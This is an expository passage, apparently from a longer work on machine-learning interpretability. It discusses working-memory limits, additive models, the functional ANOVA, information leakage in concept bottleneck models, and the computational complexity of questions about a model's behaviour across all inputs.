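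Psychologists also disagree about whether the procedures people keep in mind count towards the limit. Juan Pascual-Leone, who favours a limit near seven, argued that Cowan counted the things people remember but left out the procedures they keep active to use them. Cowan replied that Pascual-Leone's tests show each picture long enough for people to rehearse or chunk. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, tested both explanations. On the coloured squares, scores rose when people could look for five seconds instead of about an eighth of a second, as Cowan would expect. In Pascual-Leone's task, people press a different key for each feature they notice in a figure. The estimated capacity on this task was about the same with long and short viewing, and one unit higher than for briefly shown squares. Morra and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure the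 same capacity, but that a procedure takes up one unit of it in the squares test. If they are right, a person running a model in their head has slightly less room for its numbers, because remembering what to do with them also takes up capacity.

The 2026 experiments by Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan suggest that no single count is enough to describe what working memory can hold. In the first experiment, 61 adults saw three items of one type, such as three colours, sometimes followed by shapes, characters or positions on a grid. They then tried to recall everything in order. The table gives the average number of items they recalled from the first group of three.

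| What people saw after the first three items | Total items | Total groups | Recalled from the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 2.60 |
| One item of another type | 4 | 2 | 2.44 |
| Three items of another type | 6 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Three single items, each of a different type | 6 | 4 | 2.08 |
| Three groups of three, each of a different type | 12 | 4 | 1.54 |

When there were six items in total, people recalled slightly fewer of the first three if the items came in four groups (2.08) than if they came in two (2.24). A limit on items alone would not explain this. But adding items without adding groups also lowered recall of the first three, so people were not storing each group as a single chunk. People recalled more of the other three items when each was of a different type (2.04 against 1.62). Even with 12 items in four groups, people recalled fewer than five in total.

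When memory fails, people often remember the items but forget where they belong. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people's memory for word lists of different lengths. As the lists got longer, people more often gave a word from the wrong place in the list, but they very rarely gave a word that wasn't on it. Someone recalling a decision tree might likewise remember all the thresholds but attach one to the wrong question.

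### Variables that have to be considered together

Memory span measures how much a person can store, but running or understanding a model also requires using what is stored. Someone adding 79 and 86 mentally stores the result for the units while working on the tens, and doesn't use that result until it is needed. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, therefore proposed measuring relational complexity, the number of interacting variables a person must consider at the same time in a single decision.

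Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on money, there are two variables to relate, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion matters too, and matters more when the diner has plenty of money, there are three. Hunger could be a fourth, if it leads people to spend more except when they are really poor. The effect of hunger then depends on both the money and the occasion.

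The complexity of a whole task is that of its hardest step, assuming the person uses the least demanding method available. Counting peas in a box takes many steps but puts little load on the mind at any moment. By contrast, "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words, yet most people struggle with it. A reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once, because no verb's subject is certain until the others are settled. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

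Halford and colleagues put the limit for adults at about four variables, with some variation between people and tasks. They inferred this partly by analogy with several memory studies that had found a limit of about four chunks, since chunks and variables are both independent units that can carry any amount of information. The analogy is suggestive, but storage and processing might have different limits, as their own distinction between the two implies. They also asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one input depends on the value of another, and a three-way interaction involves three inputs in this way. Ten people said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way.

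Halford and three co-authors later tested performance directly in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all of whom had experience with this kind of data. The participants had to complete a written description so that it matched the graph. In one description, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, with a stronger preference for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A third variable, such as whether the cakes are iced, could then change how much stronger that preference is.

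Each variable had two values, so a three-way interaction needed eight bars, a four-way interaction 16 and a five-way interaction 32. The larger problems could have been harder simply because they had more bars to read. To control for this, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total number of bars, and one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems.

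Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. They also became less confident as the problems grew. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report, quotes remarks such as "I kept losing information". The participants were experienced and had a graph to consult, so neither unfamiliarity with graphs nor failure to remember the data explains the result well. However, there were only 30 participants and the task was unusual. Part of the difficulty may have come from sentences that combined several comparisons.

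The two papers count variables differently. In 1998, Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction had four variables. In the 2005 paper, a four-way interaction has four variables. For someone reading a model, the limit is therefore three or four interacting inputs, and people already perform worse with four than with three.

People may not notice when a task exceeds their working memory. Halford warned in a 2005 University of Queensland press release, *How much information is too much information?*, that overloaded workers may fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves something out. A reader of a model could likewise treat an input as if it always had the same effect.

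### Two ways round the limit

People obviously understand things with more than four variables. Halford and colleagues describe two methods, segmentation and conceptual chunking.

Segmentation means splitting a task into steps and doing them one after another. To check whether 4/8 = 12/24, a person can divide 4 by 8, divide 12 by 24 and compare the results. Each step involves at most three numbers, although the statement relates four. The person needs to know that this method is valid, and understanding why it works requires thinking about all four numbers together.

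Finding the steps to solve a problem can be much harder than carrying them out. Suppose that five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. What day is tomorrow? Most people find this frustrating, but if Sunday is day 1, Friday is day 6 and tomorrow is day x, the puzzle has the same form as x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. Anyone who has learned algebra can find that x = 4, which is Wednesday. Halford, Wilson and Phillips discuss both problems in a reply to their critics, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*. Students of algebra learn a series of steps for solving the equation, but a person has to grasp the puzzle's whole structure before planning any steps. The people who used worksheets from Slack and colleagues to run a neural network didn't have to plan the steps either.

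Conceptual chunking merges several variables into one. Velocity is distance divided by time, which relates three variables, but a driver can read it as a single position on a dial. The driver can then use velocity to think about acceleration, and an engineer can use acceleration to think about force, without relating more than four variables at once. But chunking hides the relations between the merged variables. The dial does not show how velocity would change if the distance grew and the time shrank, so the driver has to go back to all three variables to work that out.

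Some relations can't be split without losing information, and Halford and colleagues give a test for this. Suppose John plays tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. A person can store this as two lists, one of who plays which game and one of where each game is played. Joining the lists gives back exactly the original facts. Now suppose Mark also plays soccer at the school. The second list then has soccer in both places, and joining it to the first produces a false fact, that John plays soccer at the school. Splitting the facts by person or by place also produces false ones, so the person has to keep player, game and place together.

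Pascual-Leone objected that chunking and segmentation were loopholes. Whenever people managed a task that should have been too complex for them, the theory's defenders could say that those people must have chunked or segmented it. Halford and colleagues answered that their test shows objectively which relations can be split, and that researchers should establish independently how people do a task before predicting its difficulty. They also reported predicting the difficulty of several tasks in advance. This is a fair answer, but it means that a model's difficulty depends on the reader's method and existing chunks as well as on the model's structure.

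### Sums and interactions in a model

Suppose a credit score is the sum of eight terms: 12 + 7 − 4 + 9 − 15 + 3 + 6 − 8. A reader starts with 12, adds 7 to get 19, subtracts 4 to get 15, and continues to the answer, 10. Each step relates three quantities: the old total, the next term and the new total. The reader can forget each term after adding it. A sum of 80 terms would take ten times as long, but no step would put more load on working memory.

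Suppose a lender's rule has four yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant has a job, owns a home, has defaulted before and is applying with a partner. The rule is a table with an answer for each of the 16 combinations, and the answers follow no simpler pattern. A reader can still look up one applicant by narrowing down the table one input at a time, as in a decision tree. But the reader can't work out whether owning a home helps by considering one input at a time, because that depends on all eight combinations of the other three. Owning a home may help in some, hurt in others and make no difference in the rest. If the reader ignores one of those inputs, the conclusion will be wrong for some applicants.

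A good shorthand would make this easier. If the rule turned out to approve everyone with at least two favourable answers, the reader could replace the four inputs with a count. But the count doesn't show which answers were favourable, so the reader must look at the inputs again to tell whether a particular applicant needs the home to qualify.

The nine-parameter network from the start of the discussion has only two inputs, yet it causes the same problem. A reader can follow its calculation one multiplication or addition at a time. But to see how the score changes with age, the reader has to relate age, prior offences, both hidden units and the score, and each hidden unit depends on both inputs. The algebra that reduced the network to three formulas is a form of segmentation, because it deals with one combination of active units at a time.

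Working memory therefore puts little limit on the number of steps a person can carry out, as long as each step is small and there is somewhere to keep the results. It does limit how hard a single step can be, and it makes it impossible to contemplate a large model all at once, which Lipton included in the definition of simulatability. Long calculations fail for more ordinary reasons, such as boredom and slips. A person who makes one mistake in every hundred steps would get through 40 steps without an error only 67% of the time.

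### Paper, practice and expertise

A person who writes down each total in a sum doesn't have to remember it, and can stop partway through and come back later. Paper or other objects can also make the individual steps easier. Suppose someone hears that John is smarter than Stan and that Tom is smarter than John. Neither statement alone shows that John is in the middle, so the listener has to combine them. Halford and colleagues found that children do much better at such problems when they hear one statement at a time and can arrange blocks to match. They put each new block next to one already there, so they never have to combine two statements mentally.

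The bar graphs in the 2005 experiment displayed all the data, but participants still had to work out how the variables acted together. A printed table of a model's weights has the same drawback, unless the reader knows a procedure for working through it in small steps.

People build larger chunks with practice. Someone learning Morse code first hears separate dots and dashes, then letters, and eventually words and phrases. Larger chunks also leave room for other things. In *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* (2019), people remembered single words better when the rest of the list contained a larger chunk they had already learned. A doctor who reads a rule containing a familiar diagnosis should have more room for its other conditions than someone who has to remember a list of symptoms instead.

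Chunks of this kind take time to learn, and they work only if the same items always go together. The academics in the 2005 experiment knew how to read interactions in general, but they had never seen these particular combinations of variables. Similarly, a loan officer who has used one scorecard for years may find it easy to read but be no better than anyone else at reading a new one. When experts chunk items, they also lose sight of the relations between them. If they think of age and criminal record as a single "risk level", they may not notice that a model treats young people with long records differently from older people with short ones.

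### "Seven plus or minus two" in machine learning

Some machine-learning researchers cite Miller as a reason to keep explanations short. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) takes Miller's figure of about seven items to suggest that explanations should respect some capacity limit. It also notes that an item can be a complex chunk, and that only experiments can settle questions such as how sparse an explanation should be. This use of Miller is reasonable because it takes a general idea from the memory research without setting a maximum of seven rules.

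*Fairer Software Made Easier (using "Keys")* (2021) estimates that short-term memory holds perhaps as few as four to seven items and argues that models made of small rules are easier to explain. It relies on a theory of expertise in which experts keep many small rules in long-term memory, and each rule responds to whatever is in short-term memory. The theory holds that this lets experts decide quickly without filling up their short-term memory.

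This is a good argument for keeping each rule small, and it allows a model to have a great many rules. However, it applies to people who have already learned them. A defendant or patient seeing a model for the first time has none of its rules in long-term memory and must read them from the page.

The memory studies don't support a maximum of seven rules, whether readers can see the rules or must memorize them. Miller's seven was the number of items people could repeat in order after hearing them once. Someone with the rule list on a screen doesn't need to repeat it and can forget each rule after checking it. For someone who must memorize the list, seven is probably too high, because each rule contains several items and the reader must also remember which conclusion belongs to which conditions.

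Relational complexity supports a different restriction, on the number of inputs that interact in a single part of a model. Counting a rule's inputs is not enough. A rule that returns yes only if six conditions all hold has a clear meaning and is easy to check one condition at a time. Halford and colleagues point out that joining more conditions with "and" need not make a relation more complex. The behaviour of a table with no pattern is harder to grasp, even if the table has only four inputs.

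*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) found no evidence that people generally prefer shorter rules, and in two of the subject areas it studied, people preferred longer ones. The study tested how plausible rules seemed, so it doesn't show that longer rules are easier to use, but it is evidence against equating interpretability with brevity.

Chunking suggests another way to simplify a set of rules: define an intermediate concept once and use its name in the other rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) tested how such concepts, which it calls cognitive chunks, affect readers. People used rules to work out an answer, check a suggested answer, and decide whether changing the inputs would make that answer right or wrong. Newly defined concepts slowed them down and did more harm than repeating the same variable in several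 places.

This fits what happened to Smith's volunteers, who gained less than expected from a code they had studied for only a few minutes. A name becomes a chunk once the reader knows it well enough to use it without checking the definition. Doctors can treat "hypertensive" as one item because they learned the word years ago. A reader who has just seen an invented term for the first time has to keep track of the name, its definition and the rule that uses it.

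## Understanding each part separately

Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation in a model to mean something to the reader, but it doesn't limit the model's size. Lipton suggests, for example, reading a weight in a linear model as the strength of the association between an input and the output.

### Additive models

A linear model with familiar inputs is decomposable, but it can only draw straight lines. Additive models are more flexible. Their general form is

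f(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

where f0 is a constant, each fi is the curve for one input, and each fij is a function of two inputs. A reader can plot fij as a heat map, a grid in which colour shows the value for each combination of the two inputs. If a model pairs age with cancer, the curve for age no longer shows the whole effect of age on the total. The reader has to add the change shown in the heat map, which differs between patients with and without cancer.

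Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model of this kind to predict whether patients with pneumonia would die. Their method first fits the single-input curves, then adds only the pairs of inputs that best explain what the curves missed. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

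The terms add up to the logarithm of the odds of dying. A total of −2.2 means a probability of about 10%, and a total of 0 means 50%. A term that adds one point therefore raises one patient's probability of dying from 10% to 23% and another's from 50% to 73%. Each curve has a fixed effect on the total, but its effect on the probability depends on all the other terms.

### Counting the terms

A model with p inputs can have p curves and p(p − 1)/2 pairs. The pneumonia data has 46 inputs, which allow 1,035 pairs. Groups of three would add 15,180 terms. Caruana and colleagues kept ten pairs along with the 46 curves, so their model has 56 terms. They also trained a much larger model on 195,901 patients to predict which ones would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

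| | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 46 | 3,956 |
| Possible pairs | 1,035 | 7,822,990 |
| Terms in the model | 56 | 4,456 |
| Time to read every term, at one a minute | 56 minutes | 74 hours |

Nobody could hold even 56 curves and heat maps in mind at once, but a doctor could look through them one by one in a morning. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts can't carefully examine every term in the larger model. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each one adds to or subtracts from a particular patient's risk. Often fewer than 100 matter for any one patient.

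Sorting works well for explaining a single prediction. It is less useful for checking the model before anyone uses it, because a bad term that affects only a few patients may go unread until one of those patients arrives. Caruana and colleagues still call the larger model intelligible, which is fair if "intelligible" means that an expert could read any given term.

### How one term exposed a hazard

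In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.86 on one dataset, while logistic regression scored 0.77.

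The researchers also tried a system that learns if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This contradicts medical common sense, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average.

The rule would have been dangerous in a model that guides admissions. It would have marked people with asthma as low risk, so they would have been more likely to be sent home without the treatment that had made their risk look low.

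The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, although nobody could see it in the weights. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate them as low risk. They therefore chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

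The 2015 additive model contains the same asthma term. The researchers already knew to look for it, so finding it again is only weak evidence that reading terms uncovers hazards. The model also lowers the predicted risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. These two terms are better evidence because the original project had not flagged them. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get earlier or more aggressive care, and they would remove or redraw both terms if an investigation confirmed this.

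The heart-rate curve barely changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Apparently, whoever compiled the data had entered every normal rate as 0.

A reader could spot each of these problems from one term and some knowledge of medicine, without understanding the other 55 terms. But the asthma term stood out because its input had a familiar name and its effect had the wrong sign. If the data had not recorded asthma, the same pattern might have been spread across wheezing, respiration rate and other inputs, with no single curve looking strange. Finding the cause also required knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, which the model does not contain.

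### When the other inputs change a part's meaning

The asthma term might have had the opposite sign if the data had recorded who received intensive care. (A model that guides admissions couldn't use that input, because it isn't known until after the decision.) In Lipton's simpler example of the same problem, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

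Suppose that frail people catch flu more often and also get vaccinated more often. In these invented figures, the vaccine halves the risk for everyone:

| | Vaccinated people who catch flu | Unvaccinated people who catch flu |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Healthy | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

A model that predicts flu from vaccination and frailty gives vaccination a negative weight. If vaccination is the only input, its weight is positive, because vaccinated people catch flu more often overall. Neither weight is a mistake, since the negative one reflects a comparison between people in similar health, and the positive one reflects a comparison between all vaccinated and unvaccinated people, regardless of health. A reader therefore needs to know the model's other inputs to interpret the weight.

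Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that some of their own curves would change if they added or removed correlated inputs and retrained the model. One patient in their larger study had a 93% predicted risk of returning to hospital. The four terms that contributed most were the patient's numbers of inpatient stays in total, in the last 12 months, in the last six months and in the last three months. A new admission raises all four counts together, but the three-month curve shows how the predicted risk changes when that count rises and the other three stay the same.

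### Splitting one function in two ways

The same function of the same inputs may be divisible into parts in more than one way. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have a job and own a home. Let x1 be 1 for people with a job and 0 for everyone else, and define x2 the same way for home ownership. The output is x1·x2, which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Suppose also that half of all applicants have a job, half own a home, and the two are independent.

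Written as x1·x2, the rule is a single interaction with no separate effects, so a reader might conclude that a job does nothing by itself. But the same rule can also be written as

x1·x2 = 1/4 + (x1 − 1/2)/2 + (x2 − 1/2)/2 + (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2)

For an applicant with a job and a home, all four terms are 1/4 and the total is 1. For an applicant with only a job, the total is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. In this version, having a job and owning a home each add 1/2. The interaction adds 1/4 for people with both or neither and subtracts 1/4 for everyone else.

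Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that effects can move freely between the pair terms and the curves, because subtracting a function of x1 from the pair term and adding it to the curve for x1 doesn't change any predictions. For instance, rewriting x1 + x2 + x1·x2 as (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1 removes the separate effects of x1 and x2.

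The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) selects one version by imposing two conditions:

- Each curve fi averages to zero over the data.
- Each pair term fij averages to zero over xi at every fixed value of xj, and over xj at every fixed value of xi.

Together, these conditions ensure that a pair term contains nothing a curve could express. The product x1·x2 violates the condition on pairs because it averages 1/2 among homeowners, with a value of 0 for half of them and 1 for the other half.

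Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm repairs a pair term by repeatedly moving such averages into the curves. For the lender's rule, it works as follows:

1. Write the pair term as a table, with 1 for applicants who have both a job and a home and 0 for the other three combinations.
2. The row for people with a job averages 1/2. Move that 1/2 into the job curve, which leaves −1/2 for those without a home and 1/2 for those with one.
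3. The column for people without a home now averages −1/4, and the column for homeowners averages 1/4. Move both averages into the home curve. Every entry in the table is now 1/4 or −1/4, and every row and column averages zero.
4. The job curve is 1/2 for people with a job and 0 for everyone else, so it averages 1/4. Move that 1/4 into the constant.

The result is the longer formula above. Caruana and colleagues also adjust their terms, but only so that each one averages to zero over the whole training data. That condition allows more than one split. The lender's rule meets it when written as 1/4 + (x1·x2 − 1/4), which still has no separate terms for x1 and x2.

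Because the functional ANOVA conditions refer to averages, the answer depends on the population. *The SKIM-FA Kernel* (2021) accordingly defines the decomposition with respect to a chosen distribution of the inputs, and notes that it shows how much each term contributes to the variance of the output. Suppose that a share p of applicants have a job, the same share own a home, and the two are still independent. The lender's rule then becomes

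p² + p(x1 − p) + p(x2 − p) + (x1 − p)(x2 − p)

| Share with a job, and share with a home (p) | Separate effect of having a job | Share of the variance due to the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 5% |

The rule and its predictions are the same in every row. Having a job usually decides the outcome when nearly everyone owns a home, but rarely helps when few people do. The separate effect correctly measures how much a job matters on average among these applicants, but it depends on the applicants as well as the rule. If everyone with a job owns a home and nobody else does, the data can't determine the split, because x1, x2 and x1·x2 are always equal.

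The problem also arises in models trained on real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained a model to predict California house prices, and its heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Applying the algorithm removed this oddity. In models that imitate the COMPAS risk score, the strength of the separate effects varied considerably with the distribution the researchers used.

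Caruana and colleagues fit the curves before the pairs, which leaves less to correct. In a model trained this way on intensive-care patients, correction hardly changed the age curve but noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that is part of many pairs. The same test appears in at least three of the ten pairs in the pneumonia model, so a doctor should be more cautious about reading that curve on its own.

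### Parts with misleading names

In all these examples, the inputs at least measure what their names suggest. Images have no such inputs, because a single pixel means very little. A concept bottleneck model adds a layer of named concepts between the image and the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that first estimates whether a patch of skin shows dots or streaks, then uses those estimates to predict melanoma. A doctor can check each concept against the image and correct any that are wrong. In some newer systems with the same structure, a language model answers a fixed list of questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

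The designers name the concepts and train the model to produce numbers that match them. But the model usually expresses each concept as a number between 0 and 1, which can also carry other information. If 0.95 and 0.7 both count as "streaks present", the difference between them can give the final step information unrelated to streaks. Researchers call this information leakage.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer treatment. A model recommends treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the number for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread.

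Their main measure of leakage for a concept is

[I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)

or zero if that is negative. Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the model's number for it, and y is the answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. Suppose the answer is yes when at least one of two concepts is present, and each is present independently half of the time. The true value of one concept removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. If the model's number for that concept gives away the answer completely, the leakage is 0.62.

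Checking the accuracy of the concepts may not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on images of simple 3D shapes, both of which scored 100% on the concepts and on the answers. They then replaced each model's predicted concept values with the true values, 0 or 1. Both models already had every concept right, so this changed only the decimals. One model then did as well as its final step could have done if trained on true concepts. The other fell 67 percentage points short of that standard, so its final step must have relied on the decimals.

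High accuracy on the answers is even weaker evidence that the names are right. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers models that turn an image into a list of d numbers and then calculate each concept as a weighted sum of them. If the classes can be separated using the original numbers, random weights will very probably keep them separable once there are enough concepts relative to d. Roughly speaking, enough different sums let the final step recover the original list. Someone could call one random sum "red wing" and another "hooked beak", and the model would still classify birds well.

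One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage in hard models when they trained the concepts and the final step separately. But a hard model can't use anything outside its list of concepts, and it passes on each mistake in full. Skirzyński and colleagues use Sudoku as a test, where a board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. If a model independently misjudges each of these 1% of the time, it will reject 24% of valid boards.

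*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. The main example is a model that identifies bird species using 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. It was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model with only the concepts, and the two recognised the concepts about equally well. For a typical species, more than four of the five largest weights in the final step were also among the five largest in the concepts-only model.

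This is a good defence of the 22 named parts, but it does not make the model decomposable, because the extra numbers account for most of the gain of 26 percentage points and nobody knows what they stand for. Many small weights can matter a great deal together, even if none is among the top five. Still, keeping the extra information in separate, unnamed numbers is more honest than hiding it in a number labelled "hooked beak".

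Espinosa Zarlenga trained this model to do well when someone replaces all the concepts with their true values. In practice, a user will probably correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, found that this training does not reliably prevent partial corrections from making the answer worse. They also proved that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage hold almost perfectly. For example, the rest of the model may have learned to compensate for a concept's usual errors, and it will keep doing so after a user corrects the concept. Training that also penalises harm from partial corrections made the problem much rarer and milder, but did not eliminate it.

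Even the concept labels treated as "true" values are sometimes doubtful. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs. The labels in that collection include errors, gaps and matters of opinion.

### Asking people about formulas

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) reports an online survey that tested people on 1,000 randomly generated formulas. Each of the 334 respondents answered four multiple-choice questions about simulatability and four about decomposability.

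A typical simulatability question was to find the approximate value of (5x1 + 1)/cos(x2 − 3.14) when x1 is 8 and x2 is 6.28. The answer is −41. A decomposability question was how 5√sin(x − 3.14) behaves as x goes from −1 to 1. The function is bounded but undefined for about half the range, where the sine is negative.

The second question asks how the whole formula behaves over a range of inputs, which is closer to global understanding and is not decomposability in Lipton's sense. Some of the simulatability questions also did this by asking people to pick out a formula's graph. Virgolin and colleagues pooled the answers to both kinds of question and reported no separate results. The pooled results can't show whether some formulas are easy to calculate but hard to describe, though the answers are public, so someone could still check.

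From the pooled answers, the researchers derived a score that combines how often people were right with how confident they felt:

79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots, and a nesting is one such operation applied directly to another. The score accounts for about half of the variation between 73 groups of similar formulas, so it is only a rough guide.

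Adding a constant to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of the formula lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the outermost operation is already a sine or a square root. This fits the idea that sums are easier to understand one part at a time. In √sin(x − 3.14), a reader has to know whether the sine is negative to tell if the square root is defined, whereas each term of a sum can be evaluated separately.

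## From understood parts to behaviour across all inputs

A person can understand every curve of an additive model, or every question in a decision tree, and still not know what the model will decide for the next thousand applicants. Some questions about a model concern all its possible inputs, such as whether it ever refuses someone with no debts, how often it does so, and which inputs never affect the answer, whatever the other inputs are. An official who has to show that a lender's model does not use religion needs an answer to the last of these.

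If the model refuses one debt-free applicant, we know that it sometimes refuses such people, but showing that it never does requires ruling out a refusal for every possible debt-free applicant. Similarly, if two applicants who differ only in religion get different answers, religion affects the model's decisions. A single pair who get the same answer is little evidence that it doesn't.

### Trying every case

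A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible cases. A person who spent ten seconds checking each case would need about 121 days without a break. A computer could finish in a second or so, but each extra input doubles the work. With 60 inputs, a computer that ran a billion cases a second would need more than 36 years.

Sampling is good enough for some purposes. If 10,000 randomly chosen cases include no refusals, the model very probably refuses fewer than 0.03% of all cases. But in a million cases that could mean up to about 300 refusals, and the sample doesn't show whether there are any. If the model goes wrong in exactly one of the 1,048,576 cases, a random sample of 10,000 will miss it 99% of the time.

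A reader can establish some global facts about a model without running it. A linear model with no negative weights never lowers its output when an input rises. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, that statement covers 10,485,760 pairs of cases that differ in one input, and a reader can verify it by checking the signs of the 20 weights. The same is true of an additive model made of one-input curves that never fall.

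### A scorecard with an idle input

Suppose a lender's scorecard has six yes-or-no inputs, worth 1, 15, 21, 33, 39 and 54 points. The lender approves anyone who reaches the pass mark. Does the one-point input ever change a decision?

If the pass mark is 61, the one-point input can change the result, because 21 + 39 = 60 and the extra point reaches the pass mark. If the pass mark is 64, the one-point input never matters, because no combination of the other five inputs adds up to exactly 63. A reader who knows what each input is worth can't see this from any one of the numbers, and may have to check all 32 combinations of the other five. With 40 inputs, there would be more than 500 billion combinations of the other 39.

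This puzzle is called the subset-sum problem, in which the task is to decide whether any selection from a list of numbers adds up to a target. It is NP-hard. A problem is in P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if such a method for it would also yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists for NP-hard problems.

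### Easy and hard questions about a model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this distinction to compare decision trees (strictly, a slightly wider class in which branches can rejoin), linear classifiers and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. They worked out how hard it is to answer questions about each kind of model. Most of their questions start from a particular input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the analysis to questions about all inputs at once. The table combines results from both papers. "Easy" means in P, and "hard" means NP-hard or at least as difficult.

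| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output for this input? | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| If some inputs are fixed, can the answer still be yes? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How many inputs get a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Does this input never matter? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Does changing this input always reverse the answer? | Easy | Easy | Hard |

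Trees do well because their leaves divide all possible cases into separate groups. If a tree has 20 yes-or-no inputs and never tests the same one twice on a path, a leaf at depth 3 receives exactly one eighth of the cases. Suppose the "yes" leaves are at depths 2, 4, 4 and 5. The share of cases that get a yes is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 13/32, or 425,984 of the 1,048,576 possible cases. To find out whether an input ever affects the answer, a computer looks for two leaves with different answers whose paths conflict on that input alone.

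When some inputs to a linear classifier are fixed, it is easy to tell whether the output can still be yes, because one can set each remaining input to the value that raises the total most and check the total against the threshold. Counting how many combinations of the remaining inputs reach the threshold is harder.

Questions about behaviour across all inputs are hard to answer for neural networks because these networks can reproduce any logical circuit. Barceló and colleagues show how to build the logic gates from ordinary hidden units. With inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that computes x1 + x2 − 1, or zero if that is negative, gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it acts as an "and" gate. A unit that computes 1 − x acts as a "not" gate. Deciding whether such a network ever outputs yes is therefore as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can ever be true, which is the standard example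 of an NP-hard problem.

A network built this way is fully decomposable, since every unit stands for an "and" or "not" of things the reader already understands, and a patient person can run it on a given input. But no known theory of its parts gives a quick, general way to tell whether it outputs "yes" for any input, so decomposability and simulatability together do not guarantee understanding its behaviour across all inputs.

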